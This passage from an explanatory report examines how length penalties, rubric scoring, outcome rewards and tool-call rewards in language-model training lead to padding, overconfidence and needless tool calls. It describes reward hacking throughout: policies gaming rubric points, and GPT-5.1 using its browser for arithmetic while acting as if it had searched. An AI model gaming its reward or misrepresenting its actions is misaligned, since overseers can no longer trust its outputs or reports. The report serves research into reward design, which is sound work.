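| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | unchanged | unchanged |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers by 17%, as intended. But the policy also became more confident while getting more open questions wrong, and its stated confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. (A value of 0.5 in the last row would mean that confidence didn't predict correctness at all.) Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused these problems. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed them.

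Confidence could plausibly substitute for length because a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" uses tokens and lowers the score. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When they added a hedge to the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. A policy that drops its hedges therefore gains from both the shorter answer and the more confident tone.

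The experiment is less conclusive about why accuracy fell. With λ at 8, cutting 34 tokens was worth 2.7 points of reward, enough on the Bradley-Terry scale to turn an even choice into a 94% preference. A penalty that strong may have removed useful text as well as hedges, and the small rise in confidence seems unlikely to explain a 15-percentage-point fall alone. The result also comes from only one small policy and one reward model. It shows that a length penalty can cause serious harm that a developer isn't measuring, but a gentler or better designed penalty might not.

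Flattery could be another substitute. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery. In the training experiment, however, the policy's tendency to give in to users did not change significantly.

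Standard tests of reward models cannot rule out such substitutions, because they score a fixed set of answers and the trained policy writes new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with an example that keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same and changes only the model that training starts from. Any score computed on the test answers is then the same, even if the tester knows their true quality. Yet depending on the starting model, the policy may improve or get worse, and in either case it may or may not pick up another bias.

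A survey of 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training found none that reported enough to show it had removed one bias without strengthening another. Twelve used the corrected reward to train models or select answers and found an improvement, but did not check a stated list of other biases for side effects. Another five showed a loss of true quality in at least one setting, including the work on the method by Fein and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote the survey.

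The proposed remedy is to train at least two different starting models with the corrected reward and measure the length, confidence and flattery of their answers as well as correctness. The Qwen3-8B run with rescaled rewards passes part of this check, since its answers stayed short and its benchmark scores rose, but those figures don't show whether the model became overconfident. Even the full check would miss any bias that nobody thought to measure.

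## Rubrics that add points for each thing mentioned

A reward model gives a single score with no explanation, so length can influence it without anyone noticing. Developers can instead use a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer, often written for one particular question. A judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's output, checks the answer against each criterion, and the points add up to the reward. Developers can see which criteria earned points, but the model being trained can often earn more by mentioning more things.

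### How the points add up

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a typical formula:

reward = (weight of desired features present + weight of faults avoided) ÷ total weight

Rubrics vary in the details, but *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes a sum or average of this kind as the default.

A presence-based criterion rewards an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms of a disease or advice to see a doctor. A fault-based criterion penalizes an answer for something wrong with it, such as an invented fact. Presence-based criteria are easier to write, because an author can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every way it could be misleading or padded.

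Suppose a parent asks whether a mild fever needs a doctor. The rubric has ten criteria for things the answer should mention and one against needless material, each worth 1 point. An answer that meets six of the ten and avoids needless material scores 7 out of 11. The policy could add a paragraph on storing medicines safely, which this parent probably doesn't need. If the paragraph has a 40% chance of meeting another criterion and a 10% chance of triggering the penalty, it raises the score by 0.3 points on average. It would lower the average score only if the penalty were more than 4 points. Once the judge model has marked the answer as padded, more paragraphs bring no further penalty, because the policy can lose that point only once.

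A rubric that adds points for each thing mentioned resembles an itemised garage bill, which, like a timesheet, lists the work done but doesn't show whether it was needed. Unlike the bill, the rubric has a limited total, because its author fixes the items in advance. But the policy usually doesn't have access to the rubric while generating a response, so it scores higher by covering anything that might be on it.

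### Longer answers with more mistakes

An itemised bill can also charge for work the garage never did. Mahmoud and colleagues separated this kind of overcharging from padding. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions. In each field, they used a weak judge model (GPT-4o-mini) for one run and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) for another. A panel of three leading models then checked the results.

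The weak judge model increasingly gave points for things that weren't in the answers. In medicine, the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge model, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The stronger judge model did not prevent padding. In the medical run that used it, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics, and fault-based criteria carried 8.6%. The share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer.

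When the panel graded with the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The table shows its average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
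| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The lower rating for correctness may reflect a larger number of errors rather than a larger share of wrong statements. The panel's instructions based this rating on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two minor ones and a 3 for three or four. If one claim in 20 is wrong, an answer with 20 claims has one error and a padded answer with 60 has three. The data fit this explanation. As answers to a question met more presence-based criteria, they tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of incorrect claims barely changed (−0.01). A patient who can't tell which claims are wrong is still worse off with three errors than with one.

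The panel also had instructions to mark down padding, which accounts for some of its preference for the original model. But completeness was the only quality that improved.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the growth in length, but warn that their evidence is correlational. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while meeting fault-based criteria had no relationship with length. They did not test the cause directly by training a model on rebalanced rubrics, and they ran each setup only once.

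### Why shorter answers were no better

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes experiments that changed the reward itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the model's score on the detailed criteria of HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Appropriateness is its score on separate criteria, written by physicians, about whether an answer gets the decision right for the person asking. These separate criteria were not used in training.

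Training on summed points raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

The researchers blame the practice of adding up points. A correct decision about urgent care may earn no more than a reminder to drink water, so a model that gets the decision wrong can recover the points with easy extras. They confirmed this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

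The researchers then halved the maximum response length. Answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness barely changed, at 27.1. They therefore call length "the vehicle, not the cause". The policy uses length to collect easy points. A tighter limit doesn't change how many points each item earns, so the policy can keep naming items and leave out the discussion.

Even the shorter answers in this test were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Cutting very long answers to long ones didn't help, but answers of the original length might have done better. In another run, a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model brought answers down to 4,100 characters and raised appropriateness to 49.3. The researchers attribute this to the model having learned little. That is plausible because coverage rose only slightly, but the run doesn't rule out a benefit from brevity.

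### Grouping the criteria

A proposed remedy, called protocol-level rubrics, sorts a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups. In an urgent medical case, the groups might cover ruling out dangerous conditions, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points.

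Suppose a group of five criteria, worth 1 point each, gives all 5 points if every criterion is met and none otherwise. The policy always meets three of them, includes a reminder to drink water half the time, and independently recognises an emergency 10% of the time. Always including the reminder would add 0.5 points on average if each criterion were scored separately, but only 0.25 in the group, because the reminder matters there only when the policy also recognises the emergency. Once the policy always includes the reminder, raising the recognition rate from 10% to 60% would add 0.5 points with separate scoring and 2.5 in the group.

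The table compares the main versions. All the trained versions are averages of three runs.

| Version | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Summed points | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Summed points, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
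| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Summed points plus a criterion on staying relevant | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |

Grouping produced longer but clearly more appropriate answers than the halved limit did. This is the best evidence that how points are awarded matters apart from length. But protocol-level rubrics recovered only 38% of the lost appropriateness, and answers remained more than three times their original length. The points for different groups still add up, so the policy can score higher by addressing more groups.

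A single overall score from the judge model worked about as well, so the all-or-nothing rule isn't essential. None of the better versions gives a fixed number of points for a mention alone.

The last row also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' suspicion about missing penalties. The researchers kept the ordinary sum but added one criterion, weighted as heavily as an average group, that required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose by 8.2 points, though some improvement is unsurprising because the criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria measure. Adding it to the protocol-level rubrics raised appropriateness to 43.1, so the two remedies can work together.

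The effect of summing points depends on the judge and the subject. With summed points, appropriateness fell from 78.0 to 69.8 under a more lenient judge model, compared with a fall from 54.1 to 26.0 under the stricter one. On a simpler measure used across four fields, summed points lowered appropriateness in medicine, science and dialogue but raised it by 16 points in creative and practical writing. The researchers don't know why, though they suggest that writing models may integrate new material instead of tacking it on.

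### Charging for needless sentences

A more direct remedy is to make needless text lower the reward. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) note that an ordinary rubric measures recall, the share of the desired content that the answer covers. They add precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. To judge necessity, they give each criterion one unit of credit and divide it equally among the sentences that address it. If four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter. A judge model sets the minimum credit a sentence needs to count as necessary.

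The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is low if either one is low. Suppose an answer covers 80% of the rubric and 8 of its 20 sentences are necessary and correct. With equal weights, its reward is 0.53. Adding five sentences, only one of them necessary and correct, might raise coverage to 90% but would lower precision from 40% to 36%. The reward would fall to 0.51, whereas the ordinary rubric reward would rise from 0.8 to 0.9.

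This method cut answer length by a factor of 2.6 compared with ordinary rubric training, at similar coverage. On medical questions, the trained model beat the original in 68.0% of comparisons, against 10.6% with ordinary rubric training. However, the judge had the same instructions against padding as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, and those instructions favour shorter answers. The method also depends on a complete rubric, because useful advice missing from the rubric earns no credit and counts as needless.

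Plain length penalties have had mixed results with rubrics. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), response length stayed stable with a length penalty and grew without limit when the researchers removed it. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the benchmark score was 22.8 before rubric training, 24.6 after rubric training without a penalty on long reasoning, and 20.9 with the penalty.

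Developers can also make the rubric less predictable. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, randomly ignored some of the criteria at each training step, so that no stock phrase would always earn points. In their larger science runs, the score from a stronger judge fell 16.4 points from its peak when they ignored about half the criteria, compared with 21.5 when they used them all. Ignoring criteria at random probably does less to prevent padding, since any criterion might count and the policy still gains by covering them all.

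### When rubric training shortened answers

Rubrics don't always make answers longer. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small Qwen model on prompts with detailed instructions. Each prompt had about seven criteria written by experts. By the best-scoring checkpoint, the average response had fallen from 1,097 tokens to 733, and the rubric score had risen from 0.756 to 0.795.

The judge model probably wasn't penalizing wordiness, since it recognised only 2 of 14 overlong chatbot answers in a separate test. The kind and number of criteria are a likelier explanation. The largest gains were on style, phrasing and format, where more text rarely helps and can break an instruction. There were also far fewer criteria than the roughly 30 per question in the medical rubrics of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, so the policy had fewer separate points to collect.

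The shortening didn't last. Average length during training fell from 1,158 tokens in the first pass through the data to 782 in the third, then rose to 1,452 in the fifth, by which time the rubric score had dropped below its starting level. Autorubric is therefore evidence that rubric training can shorten answers for a while, but weak evidence that its design prevents padding.

In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) report a larger reduction. They condensed physicians' detailed HealthBench criteria into 29 general ones, and a language model selected those relevant to each prompt, about 11 or 12 on average. The table shows average answer lengths after training with different rubrics.

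| Training | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 683 |
| Five fixed, general criteria | 601 |
| Physicians' criteria for each prompt | 425 |
| Health-SCORE | 364 |

Several features could explain this. One of the 29 criteria is that a response should not be long, redundant or verbose. Answers lose a point for each listed fault they contain, such as harmful advice. Many criteria, such as interpreting test reports accurately, are too broad to satisfy with a passing mention. The policy's prompt also includes the selected criteria, which reduces the incentive to cover everything that might earn points.

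The tasks probably matter most. Training on the physicians' criteria alone, without the general rule against verbosity, removed 258 of the 319 tokens. The training questions came from the part of HealthBench that deals with health data, which includes tasks such as turning a few facts into a clinical note. In one example, the original model added examination findings the user had never mentioned, while the trained model wrote only what it had been told. Extra material in such a note is likely to be invented, which violates the criteria, whereas extra advice in answer to an open medical question may earn another point.

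No experiment changed these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. The researchers also warn that short answers don't rule out other ways of gaming a rubric, such as using stock phrases or focusing on whatever the judge model can easily detect.

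## Long reasoning when only the answer is graded

Reward models and rubrics can unintentionally reward length. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, so it can't do this, yet models trained with one have often written more and more, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did.

Extra work cuts into a fixed-price contractor's profit, but extra tokens don't reduce a model's reward when only the answer is graded. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 to the developer and a million tokens cost $10 to compute. If 2,000 extra tokens of checking raise the chance of a right answer from 90% to 91%, they cost 2 cents and add 1 cent of value. A contractor who bore that cost would leave the checking out. The model's expected reward rises by 0.01, so training favours the checking.

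Output can grow because longer reasoning raises accuracy, even if only slightly. It can also grow because a detail in the training formula favours long wrong answers over short ones.

### Why the formula favours long wrong answers

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which computes each answer's advantage by comparing its score with the others in its group. GRPO then divides the advantage equally among the answer's tokens. Leaving out the safeguards against large updates, training tries to increase this quantity for each group:

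(1 ÷ G) × Σ over answers [(1 ÷ length) × Σ over tokens (advantage × probability ratio)]

G is the number of answers, and the probability ratio is a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability before the update. Dividing by length makes the push on each token proportional to advantage ÷ length. The table shows this push for a group of 16 answers, 4 of which are right.

| Answer | Advantage | Push per token, 100-token answer | Push per token, 1,000-token answer |
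|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.73 | +0.0173 | +0.00173 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.0058 | −0.00058 |

Suppose the policy has gone wrong after 100 tokens. If it stops there, it scores 0, and the tokens that end the answer receive a strong penalty. If it writes another 900 tokens and still fails, it also scores 0, but each token receives only a tenth of that penalty. Training therefore makes short wrong answers rarer much faster than long ones. Among right answers, training favors the short ones, whose probability rises fastest.

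*RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same explanation and some evidence for it. A policy trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right answers, as one would expect if the weak penalty on long failures makes outputs longer.

The derivation in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* shows that maximising expected reward requires the same push on every token of an answer, however long the answer is, so dividing by length is a mistake if that is the goal. The researchers found this division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older training method whose formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length and dividing by length is dividing by a constant.

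### How much the formula matters

The bias doesn't necessarily make the average answer longer. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has a limited effect in GRPO because the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance. In the example, four right answers at +1.73 balance twelve wrong ones at −0.58. If right and wrong answers have similar lengths, the preference for short right answers offsets the preference for long wrong ones. The paper finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method that compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens.

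Advantages within a group always add up to zero, so when there are more wrong answers, each one receives a smaller push. This balance also weakens the argument in *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) that, until the policy can solve most of the training questions, hard ones make answers longer because they produce more wrong answers. Hard questions may lengthen answers simply because they need more reasoning.

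The measured effect can be small early in training. In *R²PO* (2026), the average wrong answer grew from 281 tokens to 295 after 100 steps of GRPO, while the average right answer stayed at about 212. This increase fits the theory, but the test had only 100 questions. The length gap between right and wrong answers is also weak evidence of bias, because hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

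Changing the formula is a better test. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a correction, Dr. GRPO, that removes the divisions by length and by the group's standard deviation. In the example group, every token of a right answer then receives +0.75 and every token of a wrong one −0.25, apart from a constant factor shared by all answers.

The researchers trained a small Qwen model on competition mathematics with each formula. At first, length rose along with reward under both. Under GRPO it kept rising after the reward gains had slowed, but the correction prevented this. On five benchmarks, the model trained with the corrected formula had about the same accuracy, and its wrong answers were much shorter. The division by length can't explain the growth under both formulas, some of which was probably useful reasoning, but it is a good explanation for much of the extra growth under GRPO.

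Removing the second division also helps when developers penalize length, because a small penalty then stays small even if every answer in the group is right. But it makes updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends the correction when responses keep getting longer without becoming more accurate.

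### When longer reasoning helps

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares models trained with length penalties of different strengths. Accuracy was often highest at an intermediate length. On the 2024 AIME competition, the best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base was right 24.7% of the time with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version trained without a penalty was right 19.5% of the time with over 12,000. Doubling the token limit when testing another model didn't remove the pattern, so cut-off answers didn't cause it.

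On the harder 2025 competition, accuracy kept rising as average reasoning length increased, from 13.3% to 21.5% for the same model and from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B. A length that is wasteful on one test can therefore be too short for another.

Some of the text that looks like padding is also useful if a developer samples many answers and takes the most common one. In the same experiments, the most common answer was correct more often as reasoning grew longer, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising. Longer reasoning also made more of the individual answers differ from the most common one.

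He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, found that length matters most on questions a model solves between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Accuracy on these questions was highest when answers were close to the average length of a correct answer, and lower when they were much shorter or longer. Length made little difference on easier and harder questions. This is a correlation, and a very long answer may be a sign that the model was already struggling with the question. Still, it suggests that much of the text on very easy questions is padding and that extra text on very hard ones often doesn't help.

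*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports a clear example of padding under an outcome reward. Ordinary training of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lengthened its average answer on MATH500, a fairly easy test for it, from 3,994 tokens to 5,006, while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. On AIME 2024, the same training shortened answers from 13,213 tokens to 11,079 and raised accuracy from 52.4% to 57.1%. The paper's GRPO formula doesn't divide by length, so if the code matches the formula, the bias caused by that division doesn't explain the growth on MATH500.

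### A model that stopped reasoning

An outcome reward can also lead to almost no reasoning. The clearest case is *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (August 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer multiple-choice questions about recordings. It compared a reward for the right answer and format with two rewards that also scored the reasoning against a rubric, one of which included a length penalty. The table shows the results on three audio benchmarks.

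| Reward | Length during training | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement training | – | 65.2% | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| Right answer and format | Fell towards zero | 75.2% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| With rubric | Kept growing | 77.2% | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| With rubric and length penalty | Stayed stable | 78.0% | 65.8% | 65.9% |

With the outcome reward alone, the model eventually gave short answers with almost no written reasoning, yet its accuracy rose on all three benchmarks. Most of the improvement from training therefore didn't depend on long reasoning. The outcome reward doesn't directly reward written reasoning or penalize padding, so a policy that can pick the right option without writing out its reasoning loses no reward by leaving it out.

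The rubric reward caused the unlimited growth, and the penalty stopped it without lowering accuracy, so the additional text was padding. The rubric runs also beat the outcome-reward runs by 2 to 4 percentage points. This suggests that some reasoning was useful, although the rubric may have helped in other ways, such as rewarding closer attention to the sound.

The two incentives could balance because of the size of the penalty. The third setup added 0.15 × (1 − length ÷ 256) to the reward, so every 256 tokens lowered the reward by 0.15. The rubric was worth up to 0.5, usually spread over five criteria, or about 0.1 each. Meeting one more criterion therefore made up for at most about 170 extra tokens. A weaker penalty left the reasoning too long, while raising it from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks.

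### Charging for each token

Developers who use only an outcome reward can also penalize length, but if the penalty per token is too high, the policy can increase its reward by sacrificing accuracy for shorter outputs. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) shows this happening to a small Llama model whose reward was 1 for a right answer minus 0.005 per token. The first three columns give the model's results on school mathematics problems, and the last gives the average reward those results imply.

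| Training steps | Accuracy | Average tokens | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.147 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.209 |

At this rate, ten more tokens increase the reward only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. The policy cut 49 tokens, which reduced its penalty by 0.245 and its accuracy by 0.183, so the reward rose while the model got worse. Much of what it cut was needed work. The penalty per token was 500 times the actual cost in the earlier example, where a right answer is worth $1 and a million tokens cost $10, or $0.00001 each.

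A gentler penalty can fail later in training. He et al. subtracted from each answer's score the share of the token limit it used, so a right answer using half the limit scored 0.5, and a wrong answer could never outscore a right one. Qwen3-4B's reasoning first became shorter with no loss of accuracy, but its average length then rose again, mainly because wrong answers were growing. The researchers suspect that continued pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to finish a solution and led to incoherent text. Their training formula also divides by length, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers and may have contributed to the growth.

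Exempting wrong answers from the length penalty removes the reward for quick guesses, but it can penalize right answers too heavily on hard questions, as *Think Dense, Not Long* explains. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and those 4 average 4,000 tokens. The 12 wrong answers count as 0 in the group mean, so the length term compares each right answer with 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and a right answer of average length counts as 3,000 tokens too long. If 15 answers are right, with the same average length, the comparison is with 3,750 tokens, and that answer counts as only 250 tokens too long. Dividing by the standard deviation can offset this, so the harm depends on the rest of the formula.

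### Target lengths

A developer can instead reward the policy for coming close to a chosen length. This discourages answers that are too long but rewards padding in those that would otherwise be short. Suppose the target is 2,000 tokens and the reward falls by 0.0001 for each token above or below it. A model that can solve a problem in 500 tokens gains 0.15 by writing 1,500 more. A level-of-effort contract similarly pays for a stated amount of work.

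*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* therefore argues for a one-sided rule, under which the model shouldn't reason for longer than a request needs but gains nothing by stopping short of that. It is hard to know how much reasoning each request needs. Rewarding length outright is no better. When He and colleagues added to the reward the share of the token limit that the model used, reasoning grew longer, but later in training the growth tended to come with more repetition.

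### Hard token limits

A hard limit cuts off an answer after a set number of tokens. Like a ceiling price, it leaves the incentive below it unchanged, so a model can still pad an easy answer that fits. But a limit can shorten answers well below the maximum, because a model trained to finish hard problems in time may also become more concise on easy ones.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* compared two limits with a penalty on right answers that were long for their group, and with the group-relative rescaling method it also used for chat.

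| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outcome reward | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| 8,000-token limit | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| 4,000-token limit | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Weak penalty on long right answers | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Stronger penalty on long right answers | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
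| Group-relative rescaling | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

On MATH500, the 4,000-token limit removed three quarters of the text and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so nearly all of that text was waste. On AIME, the same limit lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, so it also removed necessary work.

The penalty on long right answers did the opposite, preserving accuracy on AIME but greatly reducing it on MATH500. This may be because the policy often gets every answer in a group right when the question is easy. Dividing by the standard deviation would then make even a weak penalty a strong incentive to be brief, though the experiment didn't isolate this cause.

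Another approach is to train only on the shortest answers. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, the researchers sampled 16 answers per question and trained on the shortest 8. They expected shorter outputs, as earlier work had reported, but their two models produced longer ones. They suspect this happened because the long wrong answers were left out of training and so were never penalised.

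### Letting the answers set the direction

He and colleagues propose deciding separately for each question how length should affect the reward. They sort 16 answers by length and compare the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. If the shorter half is more accurate, they subtract from each answer's reward the fraction of the token limit it used. If the longer half is more accurate, they add that fraction instead. If the halves tie, length doesn't affect the reward.

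Suppose five of the shorter answers are right and only three of the longer ones. Extra length isn't improving accuracy on that question, so the method penalises it. If the figures are reversed, the method rewards length, which is intended to get the policy to use the extra tokens for reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests, with average tokens in brackets.

| Starting model | Before training | Correctness reward only | Adaptive length reward |
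|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1% (11,586) | 41.2% (9,049) | 43.8% (8,154) |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7% (11,078) | 54.8% (7,767) | 57.4% (6,907) |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9% (11,200) | 58.6% (8,371) | 59.6% (7,707) |

Even the correctness reward shortened answers here. These models already reasoned at length before training, and training limited answers to 6,144 tokens, well below the models' average length on these tests. An answer that reached the limit before giving a result received no reward, so training favored shorter answers. The adaptive method cut a further 8% to 11% of tokens and raised accuracy by 1 to 2.6 percentage points, so most of what it removed was probably unnecessary.

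The method's estimate for each question is rough, however. If only one of 16 answers is right, the direction depends on which half contains it. On questions where the full group had shown a difference, the researchers got the same direction only about three quarters of the time when they used just eight of the 16 answers. Some answers will therefore lose reward for useful reasoning or gain it for padding, even if the method gets the direction right on average.

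## Rewards that lead agents to make needless tool calls

Needless reasoning wastes only a developer's computing time, but needless tool calls can also add search fees and long waits, and an agent may make dozens of calls on one task. Tool calls are easy to count, so it is tempting to include them in a reward.

A tool call is structured text in which the model names a tool and gives its inputs. A program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then continues. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example from chemistry. To find a compound's molecular weight, their agent looks up the compound's number in a public database, gets 612298, and passes it to another tool, which returns 217.06. Both calls are necessary because the agent cannot guess the compound's number.

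A reward can encourage tool calls directly by giving a bonus for using a tool. It can also give credit for matching a reference list of calls, and whether that encourages needless calls depends on how it scores calls that aren't on the list. An outcome reward penalizes neither extra calls nor extra reasoning.

### Counting only the required calls

Dariani and colleagues trained their agent on chemistry questions that need two to six tool calls, with an average of 3.15. Each question comes with a reference list of the correct calls. The agent has 16 turns and makes one call per turn until it writes an answer.

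The researchers trained the same small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with several rewards. They skipped the usual warm-up on worked examples so that only the reward would shape its behaviour. One reward was recall, the share of the listed calls that the agent made with the right inputs. Recall takes no account of calls that aren't on the list. The other rewards used F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the agent's calls that are on the list:

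F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Reward | Calls per question | Calls to a tool already used | Questions never answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of calls | 18.33 | 49.6% | 97% |
| F1 of tool names | 3.13 | 0.6% | 0% |
| F1 of calls, including inputs | 3.06 | 1.1% | 0% |
| F1 of tool names, plus credit for reporting the results | 3.16 | 3.9% | 0% |

With recall as the reward, the agent chose 98% of the required tools, but only 20% of its calls were to tools the question needed. With F1, it made almost exactly as many calls as the questions required.

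Suppose a question needs three calls and the agent has made two of them. It could guess at the third, with a 10% chance of being right. Under recall, the guess adds 0.03 to the expected reward and can't reduce it, so the agent should keep guessing. Under F1, the agent already has 0.80 (precision 1, recall 0.67). A right guess would raise this to 1 and a wrong one would lower it to 0.67, so guessing raises the expected reward only if the chance of being right is above 40%. In general, another call raises expected F1 only if the chance that it is needed is more than half the current F1.

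The same reasoning explains the missing answers. Neither the recall reward nor the F1 reward for calls depended on the answer. Under the recall reward, writing an answer ended the attempt and any chance of matching another call. The F1 reward gave the agent a reason to stop, because once it had made the calls it was fairly sure of, another one would probably lower its score.

Many of the repeats under recall were probably new guesses at a tool's inputs. The F1 reward for tool names counts each tool once, so it doesn't penalise repeats. It also doesn't check inputs, so the agent had nothing to gain from trying a tool again and rarely did.

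Training with F1 can also remove padding that a model already had. Before training, a Llama model had a precision of 37% and a recall of 85%, which implies about seven calls per question. After training with F1, it made about three calls per question and its recall rose to 94%, so the calls it dropped were mostly padding.

An agent can match the list and still answer the question wrong. When the researchers trained the Llama model on worked examples and then used the F1 reward, its tool F1 rose from 94.8% to 95.9%, but its share of correct answers fell from 69.5% to 64.0%. The Qwen model's share of correct answers rose from 65.5% to 68.5%. With 200 test questions, these changes are only 11 and 6 questions, so chance may explain some of them. Either way, a reward for the right calls, like a level-of-effort contract, doesn't depend on the result. Giving credit for reporting the tools' results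 didn't help, because the rule required exact values. Only 57% of the numbers matched exactly, though 92% were within 1%.

### Checking the call count

An average of 18.33 calls exceeds what a limit of 16 turns with one call each allows, and Dariani and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their precision and recall figures give another estimate. If the agent made 98.25% of the 3.15 required calls, about 3.1 calls per question matched the list. Those were 19.7% of all its calls, so the total was about 15.7, as expected if 97% of attempts used all 16 turns and the rest ended early. The same calculation for the F1 reward for calls gives 3.0, close to the reported 3.06.

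The higher figure may include calls that the precision score leaves out, such as malformed ones, or turns where the agent wrote several calls at once. By either count, the agent made at least five times as many calls as it needed.

### GPT-5.1's calculator

A reward for tool use also seems to have affected a widely used product, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model sometimes used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this calculator hacking. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes it as reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developers didn't intend. Calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in the company's comparison of GPT-5 models.

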